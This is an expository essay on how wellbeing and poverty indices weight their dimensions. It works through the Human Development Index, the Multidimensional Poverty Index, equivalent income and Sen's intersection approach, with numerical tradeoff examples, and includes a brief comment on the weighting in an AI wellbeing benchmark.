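A government may know how well people's needs are met and still not know whether to spend its next million on clinics or schools. A public body can choose a single set of weights and apply it to everyone. Defenders of this approach can argue that every budget implies some weights anyway, and that publishing them gives citizens something definite to dispute. This argument doesn't require the weights to capture what is ultimately good for each person. Common weights also treat people alike, since a lost year of schooling counts the same whoever loses it.

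### Where the weights come from

In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing*, Decancq and Lugo (2013) survey eight ways of setting weights and sort them into three classes: normative, data-driven and hybrid.

Normative weights rest on someone's judgement of what matters. Officials might ask experts, use market prices, or weight every dimension equally. The effect of equal weights depends on how officials divide up the dimensions, so they are less neutral than they look. If health, education and income each count for a third, splitting education into adults' and children's schooling raises its share to half, because two of the four equally weighted dimensions now measure education.

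Data-driven weights come from statistics about who has what. A statistician might give more weight to a hardship that few people suffer, or use principal component analysis, which gives more weight to indicators that vary together. Such methods can be useful for summarising large datasets. But if every household in a country had electricity, the electricity indicator would stop varying and principal component analysis would give it no weight, even though losing power would be just as bad for people as before.

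Hybrid weights combine data with people's own values. Researchers can ask people to choose between goods, or estimate how much each good contributes to reported life satisfaction. Suppose they find that one step up a health scale adds half a point of satisfaction and doubling someone's income adds a quarter of a point. Making up for a lost step of health would then take two doublings, or four times the income. A life-satisfaction theorist could accept this rate if the estimates were causal, but a list theorist would ask why satisfaction should determine it. People who adapt to an illness may also report high satisfaction, which would lower the weight on health.

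In an earlier version of the survey, Decancq and Lugo propose that weights be explicit, that whoever sets them consider the tradeoffs they produce, and that the weights respect people's preferences. The second principle is easy to neglect because the tradeoffs also depend on how an index transforms and combines its dimensions. The Human Development Index weights its three dimensions equally, but few of its users would guess the resulting tradeoffs.

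### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme uses the Human Development Index (HDI) to compare countries' health, education and income. Its *Human Development Report 2026* estimates that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the calculation has two steps. The first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum:

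(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin, 2023 | Benin's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected schooling of children (years) | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

UNDP averages the two schooling figures, which gives Benin an education index of 0.396. For income it uses logarithms, on the ground that each extra dollar does less to expand what people are able to do. The second step takes the geometric mean of the three results:

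HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3) = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

Before 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which would give Benin a score of 0.525. The switch to the geometric mean made it harder to offset a weak dimension with a strong one. Within education, UNDP still lets a gain in one schooling index fully offset an equal loss in the other, because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are keen to enrol their children.

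### The price of a year of life

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion (2012) argues that the index's new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. He tests this by asking how much extra income would keep a country's score constant if its life expectancy fell by a year, a method he explains in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*.

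We can apply his test to the 2025 formula. Benin's life expectancy is 40.8 years above the minimum, so losing one year reduces its health index by about 2.5%. To keep the HDI constant, the income index must rise by the same proportion. For small changes, this requires extra income of

income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

For Benin, this is 3,806 × 3.64 / 40.8, or about $340 per person per year. The table compares this price with the price an arithmetic mean would imply, using the same minimums and maximums. The first row is invented. The figures for Costa Rica and Kuwait use data from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

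| | Income per person | Life expectancy | Price, geometric mean | Price, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary poor country | $300 | 50 | $11 (3.7% of income) | $31 (10.2%) |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $340 (8.9%) | $390 (10.2%) |
| Costa Rica | $23,417 | 80.8 | $2,100 (9.0%) | $2,400 (10.2%) |
| Kuwait | $56,612 | 80.4 | $5,900 (10.5%) | $5,800 (10.2%) |

A year of life is worth about 17 times as many dollars in Kuwait as in Benin. Most of this gap comes from the logarithm of income, so it would exist with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. The geometric mean makes a large difference only in the imaginary country, where it cuts the dollar value of a year of life by nearly two thirds. As income approaches the $100 minimum, the income index approaches zero, so a few extra dollars raise it by a large proportion.

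In the working-paper version of his article criticising the 2010 HDI, Ravallion warned that slight economic growth could raise a poor country's HDI even if its health system collapsed. Under the 2025 formula, which has different minimums and maximums, the imaginary country would need growth of about 4% to offset losing a year of life expectancy, while Benin would need nearly 10%. The warning is therefore serious for countries near the income minimum but much weaker for one like Benin.

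The economist Sudhir Anand raised a related objection, described in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*. He thinks an extra year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one, and points out that the old formula, an arithmetic mean, met this condition, while the new one, a geometric mean, does not. He is right about the formulas if we measure value in points on the index. Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life expectancy adds about 0.005 to any country's score, but under the geometric mean it adds about 0.0042 to Benin's and 0.0047 to Kuwait's. If we measure value in dollars, a year of life has different values in the two countries under both formulas.

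It is less clear that the dollar prices should be equal. A dollar buys more important things for someone in Benin than for someone in Kuwait, so a lower price need not mean that a life in Benin matters less. People's willingness to pay to avoid a risk of death also rises with income. The same article cites Miller's estimate that the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for a reduction in risk that saves one of its members, is between 120 and 180 times national income per person. But officials should not use these prices to judge where an extra year of life would do the most good, because the prices partly reflect what people can afford.

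Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI against Ravallion and other critics. According to *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion 2010), Rodríguez replied that the tradeoffs are irrelevant to the HDI, and that it is even "incorrect" to calculate a monetary value for longevity. Ravallion finds this hard to reconcile with Rodríguez's view that the old index was deficient because it assumed constant tradeoffs. If tradeoffs are a reason to replace the old formula, they are surely relevant to judging the new one.

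The best version of the defence is that the HDI measures what people are able to do and be, using income as a proxy for what health and education leave out. The $340 would then describe how the index behaves, without implying that anyone in Benin should accept that sum for a year of life. This reply is fair if people use the HDI only to draw attention to rich but unhealthy countries. It fails once a government tries to raise its score, because the government would then have a reason to trade years of life for income at that rate.

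Ravallion also objects that the 2010 formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return. In Benin, the 2025 formula counts one more year of adults' schooling as equal to about 31% more income. If a year of schooling raised earnings by 10%, the index would value it at about three times that return. That year also offsets a loss of about 3.4 years of life expectancy. A list theorist who values knowledge highly might defend a rate near this. To defend it, a hedonist would need evidence that schooling brings Beninese adults a very large amount of pleasure.

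These rates depend heavily on the minimums. UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. If it chose 40 instead, the income that counts as much as a year of life expectancy in Benin would almost double, to about $670, although the three dimensions would still have equal weights. The maximums matter too, because income above $75,000 adds nothing to a country's score. In the nine countries above that level in 2023, no further rise in income could make up for any loss of life expectancy.

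### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative also publish a poverty index that applies the same weights to every household. It uses a method devised by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, which adds up each household's weighted hardships and classifies the household as poor if the total reaches a threshold.

UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) gives health, education and living standards a weight of one third each, divided equally among the indicators within each dimension. The two health indicators are undernourishment and the death of a child in the past five years. The two education indicators are whether anyone has completed six years of schooling and whether all school-age children attend school. Each of these four has a weight of 1/6. The six indicators of living standards are electricity,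 sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and assets, and each has a weight of 1/18.

UNDP gives the example of a household of five in which someone is undernourished. The family has no electricity, adequate sanitation or safe water source, and cooks with a fuel such as wood or dung. Its score is

1/6 + 4 × 1/18 = 7/18, or 38.9%

The cutoff is one third, so all five people count as poor. A score between one fifth and one third would make them "vulnerable" to poverty, and a score of at least one half would put them in severe poverty.

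The index for a population is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. In UNDP's example, 16 of the 20 people in four households are poor and have an average score of 56.3%, so the index is 0.8 × 0.563 = 0.45.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) estimates that 1.2 billion people are poor in this sense, or 18.9% of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered. That is 51.5 million more than in the previous update, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). WAM's *Rise in poverty is ‘a wake-up call for the world’* (2026) attributes nearly 16 million of the increase to updated population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey, so that part does not reflect new evidence of hardship.

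The weights imply some tradeoffs that parents would reject. For example, a child's death counts as much as lacking electricity, adequate sanitation and clean cooking fuel together, since 1/6 equals 3/18. A defender can reply that the index includes the death as evidence of poor health in the household, just as Taylor's markers can indicate well-being without measuring how much each loss matters. This reply is reasonable when the index is used to count poor people, but it means that a government should not use the weights to choose between preventing children's deaths and connecting homes to the grid.

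The cutoff also affects tradeoffs. If the family of five gets clean cooking fuel, its score falls from 7/18 to 6/18, and it still counts as poor. If it then gets electricity, its score falls to 5/18, and it no longer counts as poor. Because the index doesn't count the remaining hardships of people below the cutoff, the first improvement lowers the family's contribution by 1/18 per person and the second by 6/18. The two improvements have the same weight, but an official who wanted to lower the index would have six times as much reason to provide the second.

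The World Bank's multidimensional poverty measure also has three equally weighted dimensions, but they are money, education and basic infrastructure. It does not include health. Living on less than $3.00 a day has a weight of 1/3, and lacking electricity has a weight of 1/9. A child missing school has a weight of 1/6 in both the World Bank's measure and UNDP's index. Although both weight their dimensions equally, lacking electricity counts for two thirds as much as a child missing school in the World Bank's measure and a third as much in UNDP's.

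### How many comparisons survive a change of weights

Disputes over the official weights would matter less if most rankings stayed the same under any reasonable weights. James Foster, Mark McGillivray and Suman Seth developed tests for this in composite indices. The strictest test requires one country to rank above another under every set of positive weights. For the HDI, this happens only if the first country scores at least as high as the second on health, education and income, and higher on at least one of them.

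The twelve countries ranked 51 to 62 in UNDP's 2025 report, from Türkiye to Costa Rica, form 66 pairs. Only two pairs have one country ahead in all three dimensions: Bulgaria over Kazakhstan, and Seychelles over Saint Kitts and Nevis. For each of the other 64 pairs, some set of weights would reverse the order.

Many of those weights would be absurd, such as 99% for education. But even if every dimension must have between a quarter and a half of the weight, only about one in five of the comparisons comes out the same way under all the allowed weights. With equal weights, Kuwait scores 0.852 and Georgia 0.844. If education counted for half and the other dimensions for a quarter each, Georgia would score 0.855 and Kuwait 0.810.

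Countries next to each other in a ranking are the hardest to compare. All twelve have longer lives, more education and higher incomes than Benin, so no choice of weights could put Benin ahead of any of them. A random pair of countries would therefore be much more likely to pass the test than a pair from this group. The HDI reliably separates countries that are far apart, but the order of countries with similar scores mostly reflects UNDP's choices.

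Governments care about small differences too. EdexLive's *India enters high human development category* reports that India reached 0.700 in the 2026 edition, the minimum for that category. With the 2025 formula, India's published figures give indices of about 0.81 for health, 0.60 for education and 0.70 for income. Its overall score would be 0.725 if health counted for half, and 0.674 if education did. UNDP calculates the boundaries between categories with the same formula, so those would change too, but countries with better schools and shorter lives than India would rise relative to it if education counted for half and fall if health did.

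The designers of the poverty index tested it by giving each dimension in turn half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Alkire and Santos (2014), in *Measuring Acute Poverty in the Developing World*, found that most pairs of countries stayed in the same order. The weights can still matter for particular families, as the same test shows when applied to UNDP's four example households, which include the family described above (household 3).

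| Household | People | Equal thirds | Health half | Education half | Living standards half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22.2% | 29.2% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 72.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 38.9% | 41.7% | 29.2% | 45.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| *Share of people who are poor* | | 80% | 80% | 55% | 80% |

Three of the households keep their status throughout. Household 3 has no hardship in education, so it is no longer classed as poor when education counts for half, and the poverty rate falls by 25 percentage points. A country's rank can stay the same after such changes if its neighbours' rates fall by similar amounts, but a family may still lose a benefit because of the weights.

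### Taking the weights from the public

A public body could avoid imposing its own values by asking citizens for theirs. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot propose an index of well-being weighted by people's stated preferences. They listed many aspects of well-being and asked Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. They used these choices to estimate how much people valued a small improvement in each aspect. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom.

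These findings count against an index based on happiness alone for anyone who thinks people's preferences should set the weights. A desire theorist has the most reason to welcome the method, though she would worry about hypothetical choices that people make quickly and with little information. A hedonist could treat the answers as evidence about what brings pleasure, and correct them where people predict their own pleasure badly.

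The body must still combine different people's answers, and the result can depend on whether it measures value in units of health or units of knowledge. In the earlier example, the hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist value a unit of knowledge at 1/3, 2/3 and 1 unit of health, which average 2/3. Equivalently, they value a unit of health at 3, 1.5 and 1 units of knowledge, which average about 1.83. Suppose the clinics provide 10 units of health and the schools provide 16 units of knowledge. Using the first average, the schools are worth about 10.7 units of health and are the better choice. Using the second, the clinics are worth about 18.3 units of knowledge and are the better choice.

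The geometric mean of the three rates removes the inconsistency. It values a unit of knowledge at about 0.61 units of health whichever way we start, so the clinics come out ahead. But it gives the list theorist no reason to think 0.61 is the right rate for her.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development instead lets visitors to its online Better Life Index decide how much each of 11 topics should count. Someone who cares mostly about health can therefore get a different ranking of countries from someone who cares mostly about income. The organisation could average these choices to produce a common set of weights, but visitors to such a website are unlikely to be typical of the public.

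### Equal weights in an AI benchmark

Developers who want to score AI systems on well-being face the same choice. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, released in 2025, tests language models on seven dimensions: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, material stability, and faith and spirituality. Other language models judge the answers. The benchmark's designers combine the seven scores with a geometric mean, as UNDP does in the HDI.

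Suppose a model scores 80 on six dimensions and 40 on faith and spirituality. The arithmetic mean is 74.3 and the geometric mean is 72.5. With the geometric mean, a small improvement in faith and spirituality raises the overall score twice as much as an equal improvement in health. A developer training a model to do well on the benchmark would therefore have the most reason to improve its weakest dimension.

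This makes sense if all seven dimensions matter for everyone who uses the model. But many hedonists would value faith only for the comfort and company it brings, and a desire theorist would give it no weight for a user who wanted nothing to do with religion. The benchmark scores a model's answers, so higher scores are not direct evidence that its users' lives go better. If developers trained models to score well on it, however, the same weights would shape the advice given to believers and atheists.

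## Using each person's own tradeoff rates

A common index gives the same score to a mountain guide and a novelist who have the same income and the same bad knee, though the guide may mind the knee far more. Some economists would therefore take the weights from each person's own values. In *Inequality, income, and well-being*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) defend a leading proposal of this kind, the equivalent income measure.

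Knowing people's tradeoff rates is not enough to compare how well off they are. As with the list theorist's weights earlier, doubling all the guide's weights would change none of her choices. We can work out from her rates which of two lives she would prefer, but not whether she is better off than the novelist. Equivalent income provides a common unit for that comparison.

### Equivalent income

A person's equivalent income is the income at which they would find a life with reference levels of health and other non-monetary goods exactly as good as their actual life. Suppose the reference level is full health, and Nadia and Peter each earn €30,000 a year and are in the same poor health. Nadia would give up €10,000 a year to be fully healthy, and Peter would give up €3,000.

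equivalent income = actual income − what the person would pay to reach the reference levels

Nadia: 30,000 − 10,000 = €20,000

Peter: 30,000 − 3,000 = €27,000

Nadia therefore counts as worse off than Peter, because poor health is worse for her by her own standards. If they also lacked company or leisure, the payment would be the amount each would give up to reach all the reference levels at once.

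People on low incomes cannot offer much for better health, but their equivalent incomes are still low. Someone who earns €8,000 might offer only €2,000 for full health. In a cost-benefit analysis, such a low offer would be a reason to spend the money on someone else. Here we subtract the offer from her income, so her equivalent income is €6,000 and she ranks far below Nadia.

Decancq and colleagues want a measure that a government can use to decide who should gain from redistribution. They use income as the unit but don't assume that only money matters. They define preferences as people's informed and considered views about what makes a good life, which may differ from what people choose. Blanchet and Fleurbaey recommend adding equivalent income to national accounts, which include real income but nothing else that affects well-being.

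### Why not ask people how satisfied they are?

A life-satisfaction score also reflects what the person cares about, and it is much easier to collect. But it depends on the person's standards as well as on how their life is going. Decancq and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose a limb may eventually report being satisfied with their lives again, though they still strongly prefer not to be disabled. Decancq and colleagues also imagine two people in the same job. One comes from a poor family, had little schooling and is glad to have found work, while the other has rich parents and a degree and thinks he deserved better. If satisfaction measured well-being, a government would have a reason to take money from the contented worker and give it to the disappointed graduate.

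Equivalent income avoids this result because it uses only how people rank possible lives. If two people rank lives the same way, the one whose life ranks higher has the higher equivalent income, however satisfied each feels. Suppose two healthy people would both rather earn €40,000 than €20,000. The one who earns €20,000 rates their satisfaction 8 out of 10, and the one who earns €40,000 rates theirs 6. Their equivalent incomes are €20,000 and €40,000, so the richer person counts as better off.

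This is a good reason to prefer equivalent income if the scores differ only because the two people expect different things from life. But if the poorer person really enjoys her life more from day to day, a hedonist would say that she is better off, whichever income they would both choose.

### Estimating the rates

Economists can infer some tradeoff rates from choices. People who accept lower pay for shorter hours, for example, show something about how much they value leisure. But nobody can buy full health, and people's choices can reflect mistakes, poor information or social pressure.

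Researchers can use surveys to ask about goods that people cannot choose. In contingent valuation, they ask how much income someone would give up to reach the reference levels, which gives a separate figure for each person. In a choice experiment, they describe pairs of lives that differ in income, health and other respects, and ask which life the respondent would prefer. If the answers imply that one step on a health scale is worth €2,000, someone three steps below full health has an equivalent income €6,000 below her actual income. However, *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income* (Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods, notes that methods like choice experiments generally capture differences between groups, not between individuals.

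Researchers can also estimate the rates from satisfaction scores. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, in *What good is happiness?*, propose ignoring the level of satisfaction that people report and using only the preferences behind their answers. If β is the effect of the logarithm of income on satisfaction, γ is the effect of one step of health, and the person is d steps below the reference level, then

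equivalent income = actual income × e^(−γd/β)

In the earlier example, one step of health was worth two doublings of income, so a person who earns €30,000 and is one step below the reference level has an equivalent income of €30,000 / 4 = €7,500. A habit of giving high scores doesn't change this result, because the method uses only the ratio of the effects of health and income on satisfaction. But the method gives tradeoff rates only for groups, and it assumes that satisfaction scores rank lives in the same order as people's considered preferences. Da Costa and colleagues call this assumption untestable.

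All these methods have large errors. Da Costa and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies that compared choice experiments with other evidence. More than half of the studies found that hypothetical choices gave significantly biased results. In a review of choice experiments about the environment, 45% of the estimates were sensitive to minor changes in the design. Answers to direct questions can depend on the first amount the survey mentions, a problem that Burone and Leitner (2025) study in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*.

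Satisfaction data have a different problem. If a survey measures income badly, the estimated effect of income tends to be too small, and health looks more valuable than it is. In the example, if doubling someone's income really added as much satisfaction as one step of health, the equivalent income would be €15,000 instead of €7,500.

*Eliciting preferences for well-being measurement* (2025), by da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, tested four methods on almost 2,000 people in France and found large differences between the resulting values. An estimate of one person's equivalent income is therefore much less precise than it looks when stated in euros.

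### A survey in the Netherlands

Some people may have no exact tradeoff rate. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) report a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults about income, health and social relations, with perfect health and perfect social relations as the reference levels. Respondents compared their own lives with a series of alternatives and could answer "Don't know". About 26% said at least once that they could not rank their own life against an alternative.

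These respondents also tended to take longer to answer, which suggests that they found the comparison difficult and were not just rushing. Burone and Decancq leave open whether it was difficult because the questions were unfamiliar or because the goods cannot be fully compared, as Raz thought was true of the two careers.

When someone can't rank every alternative, the survey gives a range for her equivalent income. Suppose one person's range is €10,000 to €30,000 and another's is €17,000 to €19,000. The person with the wide range is worse off if we compare the lower ends and better off if we compare the upper ends. Burone and Decancq show that, given four conditions on the measure, well-being must be a weighted average of the two ends:

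well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

The conditions do not determine α, which can be anything from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5, the person with the wide range scores €20,000 and the other scores €18,000. With α at 0.25, they score €15,000 and €17,500, which reverses their order.

The choice of α had a large effect in the Dutch data. Only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth by their lower ends were also in the bottom tenth by their upper ends, and the Gini coefficient of inequality varied by up to five points. Two thirds of the people placed at the very bottom by their lower ends had answered "Don't know", and they were there mainly because their ranges were wide, not because their incomes were low. A government that used the lower end to protect anyone who could be badly off could therefore overlook people who clearly were badly off in favour of people who were unsure.

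### Choosing the reference levels

Critics have long objected that the reference levels are arbitrary, even though the ranking depends on them. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced a similar measure in 1974, and it lost popularity after Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised this and other objections in 1988. The table shows the problem for Nadia and Peter. In the last row, we assume that Nadia would need an extra €12,000 a year to accept even worse health, and Peter an extra €4,000.

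| Reference level | Nadia | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | €20,000 | €27,000 |
| Their present health | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Worse health | €42,000 | €34,000 |

Nadia is worse off than Peter in the first row, equally well off in the second, and better off in the third, though neither person's life or preferences change.

Decancq and colleagues reply that the choice need not be arbitrary, because we can choose reference levels at which we are willing to compare people by income alone. If Nadia and Peter both recovered, Nadia would still care more about health, but since she would be healthy, her caring more would be no reason to think her better or worse off than Peter. While they are both ill, her stronger wish to be well does seem relevant. Normal or full health, unlike their present poor health, is therefore a sensible reference level.

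This reply works well for health because nearly everyone wants to be healthy and health has a natural upper limit. Working hours are more difficult, since some people love their jobs and others want to work as little as possible, so Fleurbaey and Blanchet suggest using each person's own ideal. Goods with no upper limit, such as knowledge, are harder still. Nobody has full knowledge, and a very high reference level would make everyone's equivalent income tiny. Researchers could use the median level instead, but Decancq and colleagues admit that this is rather ad hoc. The approach is therefore least secure for goods like knowledge, where the hedonist and the list theorist disagreed most in the earlier example.

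The choice of income as the unit also matters. We could instead measure well-being in years, by asking how long a life at reference levels of income and health would have to last to be as good as the person's actual life. Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2025) find in *Equivalent income versus equivalent lifetime* that the two measures can rank people in opposite orders.

### Adapted and uninformed preferences

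Equivalent income corrects for people who lower their standards, but not for people whose tradeoff rates have adapted. Suppose Peter would pay only €3,000 for full health because he has been ill since childhood and cannot imagine being well. His long illness is then part of the reason he counts as better off than Nadia.

Decancq and colleagues would answer that the measure should use Peter's informed preferences. This is right in principle but difficult to apply. They themselves ask whether someone who has been ill for a long time can judge tradeoffs in normal health. Researchers can record Peter's choices, how much he says he would pay and how satisfied he says he is, but they can't observe what he would offer after a year of good health.

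Another defence is that people are responsible for their own values. John Rawls argued that treating people as autonomous means letting them take responsibility for their goals. Ronald Dworkin thought that nobody can sensibly identify with a preference and also demand compensation for it as if it were a handicap. Critics including Richard Arneson, G. A. Cohen and John Roemer reply that preferences often come from upbringing and social influences that people did not choose. The appeal to responsibility is less convincing for Peter than for someone who has known good health and would rather spend the money on travel.

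### Having more of everything and being worse off

Equivalent income can also rank one person below another who has less of everything. Suppose Clara earns €30,000 and Tom earns €28,000. Both are in poor health, but Clara's health is slightly better. Clara would pay €15,000 for full health, and Tom would pay €3,000. Clara's equivalent income is therefore €15,000 and Tom's is €25,000, so Tom counts as better off.

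This conflicts with a version of dominance that applies between people, on which anyone with more of every good is better off, whatever the two people want. Any measure that respects people's preferences about their own lives will face the same conflict if their preferences differ in the right way. To see why, suppose that each of them could have a different life:

| Life | Income | Health (out of 10) | Would pay for full health | Equivalent income |
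|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara now | €30,000 | 5 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Clara's alternative | €20,000 | 8 | €4,000 | €16,000 |
| Tom now | €28,000 | 4 | €3,000 | €25,000 |
| Tom's alternative | €21,000 | 9 | €500 | €20,500 |

Clara prefers her alternative, and Tom prefers his life now. If we accept both dominance and their preferences, we have to say all of the following:

- Clara now is better off than Tom now, because she has more of both goods.
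- Tom now is better off than in his alternative, because he prefers his life now.
- Tom in his alternative is better off than Clara in hers, because he has more of both goods.
- Clara in her alternative is better off than now, because she prefers it.

Together these imply that Clara is better off now than she is now, which is impossible. The argument doesn't use money as a measure or any reference level, so choosing a different unit or reference level would not avoid the contradiction.

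Decancq and colleagues credit versions of this result to Bernt Christian Brun and Bertil Tungodden, to Fleurbaey, and to Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu. In *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (2004), Brun and Tungodden direct their version at Amartya Sen's proposal to compare people only where every relevant set of weights ranks them the same way. Even this limited proposal implies that Clara is better off than Tom, because she comes out ahead under any positive weights.

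In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) prove a related result about redistribution. Many people think it is an improvement to transfer goods from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less, as long as their positions are not reversed. Many also accept the Pareto principle, which implies that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the two principles conflict whenever people's preferences differ, even slightly.

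Suppose an official can transfer medical care as well as money. She first moves some care from Clara to Tom, who has less of everything but hardly wants the extra care. Both then move to different lives that each slightly prefers, in which Tom has more of everything than Clara. The official then moves some money from Tom to Clara, who would rather have kept her care. Each step is an improvement under one of the two principles, but both people can end up with lives they like less than the ones they started with.

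Someone who gives priority to preferences can keep a weaker principle, which approves such transfers only between people with the same preferences. Fleurbaey and Maniquet argue in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* that even this minimal aversion to inequality, combined with respect for preferences, requires giving absolute priority to the worst-off.

Absolute priority also answers another objection from Blackorby and Donaldson. Suppose that with an extra €1,000, a poor patient would offer €600 more for full health and a rich patient would offer €200 more. The poor patient's equivalent income would rise by €400 and the rich patient's by €800, so a government that added up equivalent incomes would give the money to the rich patient. Absolute priority for the worst-off avoids this, but it also lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to people who would remain better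 off. Many people who want to reduce inequality would find that too extreme.

Giving up dominance is not obviously right. Tom would rather have Clara's income and health than his own, and Clara would not want to swap with him. They agree that Clara's situation is better, but the ranking puts Tom ahead. The best defense of the ranking is that Clara has to live with her own preferences, not Tom's. She would give up half her income to be well, so being ill takes away much more of what she wants from life than it does for Tom.

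This reply is convincing for health but less so for luxuries. If the reference level for housing were a mansion, someone who longed for one would count as badly off in a comfortable house. Defenders can avoid this by choosing modest reference levels, but then they need a view about which unmet wants should count.

### Whether the approach is neutral

Much like Haybron and Tiberius, Decancq and colleagues start from the value judgement that society should care about what people care about. They do not offer equivalent income as a theory of what is ultimately good for people. People can care about pleasure, friendship or knowledge, and the measure can include their feelings as one dimension alongside health and income. If someone cared only about her own feelings, the measure would rank her possible lives as a hedonist would.

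Most people also care about things other than pleasure, so the hedonist will reject some of their rates. Suppose a man would give up many pleasant evenings for a title that would bring him no pleasure. Making the exchange would raise his equivalent income, but the hedonist would say it made him worse off. Ira would have paid nothing to keep the friendships he let lapse, so losing them would not reduce his equivalent income, but a list theorist may think he lost something of value.

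Within a single life, the approach matches the version of desire theory that counts only informed desires, but it differs from desire theory when it compares people. If Nadia came to want both health and money twice as strongly, she would make the same tradeoffs and have the same equivalent income. On Parfit's summative version of desire theory, her fulfilled and unfulfilled desires would all count for twice as much. A desire theorist who thinks strength of desire matters between people could therefore accept Nadia's own tradeoffs and still reject the claim that Peter is better off.

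Hedonists and list theorists could accept equivalent income as a fair way for a government to treat citizens who disagree about the good life, but not as a measure of well-being, unless people's informed tradeoffs happened to match those their theory implies.

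## Acting only where every theory gives the same ranking

A hedonist and a list theorist might both reject the weights in a public index and the tradeoff rates that people apply to their own lives. But neither could complain of being overruled if a government made only the changes that every theorist considered improvements. Amartya Sen developed a rule of this kind, the intersection approach, in which one option ranks above another only if it scores higher under each of several sets of weights.

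Sen applied the rule to conflicts between people. He asked whether Nero's gain in welfare from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Nobody knows exactly how to compare one person's welfare with another's, but no sensible comparison would favour Nero. Sen therefore let the weight on each person's welfare vary within limits, and accepted only the conclusions that held for every set of weights within those limits.

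The rule produces a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that such a ranking is enough for many political decisions. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery, though Smith would probably have left more to markets afterwards than she would have liked. They could agree that ending slavery would be an improvement without agreeing on the ideal society. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply the same idea to people who disagree about how much inequality matters, for example when governments respond to a pandemic.

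### The set of unanimous improvements

Dominance is the strictest version of the intersection approach because it requires agreement under every set of positive weights. The hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist from the earlier example also agree in some cases where neither option dominates. For instance, they all approve when a person trades one unit of entertainment for one of relationships (+2, +1 and +2), even though this means losing some of a good that all three value.

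We can picture a change as an arrow that starts from the person's present life, in a space with one axis for each good. A theorist who gives each good a fixed weight divides this space in half with a flat boundary through the starting point, and approves of every arrow on one side. The unanimous improvements are the arrows on the approved side of every theorist's boundary. They form a cone, so doubling the size of a unanimous improvement gives another unanimous improvement.

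With only knowledge and entertainment, the space is a plane and the cone is a wedge. The list theorist accepts losing a unit of knowledge only in return for more than three units of entertainment, and the hedonist accepts losing a unit of entertainment only in return for more than two units of knowledge. Each theorist approves of half the plane, or 180 degrees. Both approve of a wedge of 135 degrees, while dominance covers only 90.

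Adding the desire theorist does not change the wedge, because she trades the two goods one for one, a rate between the other two. Adding a scholar who values a unit of knowledge at ten units of entertainment would narrow the wedge to about 122 degrees. Admitting more extreme rates shrinks it towards the 90 degrees of dominance.

The set of unanimous improvements could shrink further if we also admit an ascetic who thinks entertainment is bad for people. Showing a film that costs nobody anything would then no longer be a unanimous improvement. This is a serious weakness of the intersection approach, since anyone with a strange enough theory gets a veto. Taylor's restriction to mainstream theories would keep the ascetic out, but somebody has to decide which theories count as mainstream. The approach avoids giving theories exact weights only because someone decides whether to include each theory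 fully or exclude it.

Theorists can compare outcomes without fixing the weight of each good. Argyris and colleagues (2023), in *Value driven multidimensional welfare analysis*, start from dominance and allow any measure of welfare on which more of a good is never worse. They can also assume diminishing returns, which can settle comparisons that dominance leaves open. Suppose one person has 8 units of knowledge and 2 of friendship, another has 2 and 8, and a reform would give each of them 5 and 5. If the same measure applies to both people and has diminishing returns, the reform does not reduce their total welfare, however much weight knowledge gets.

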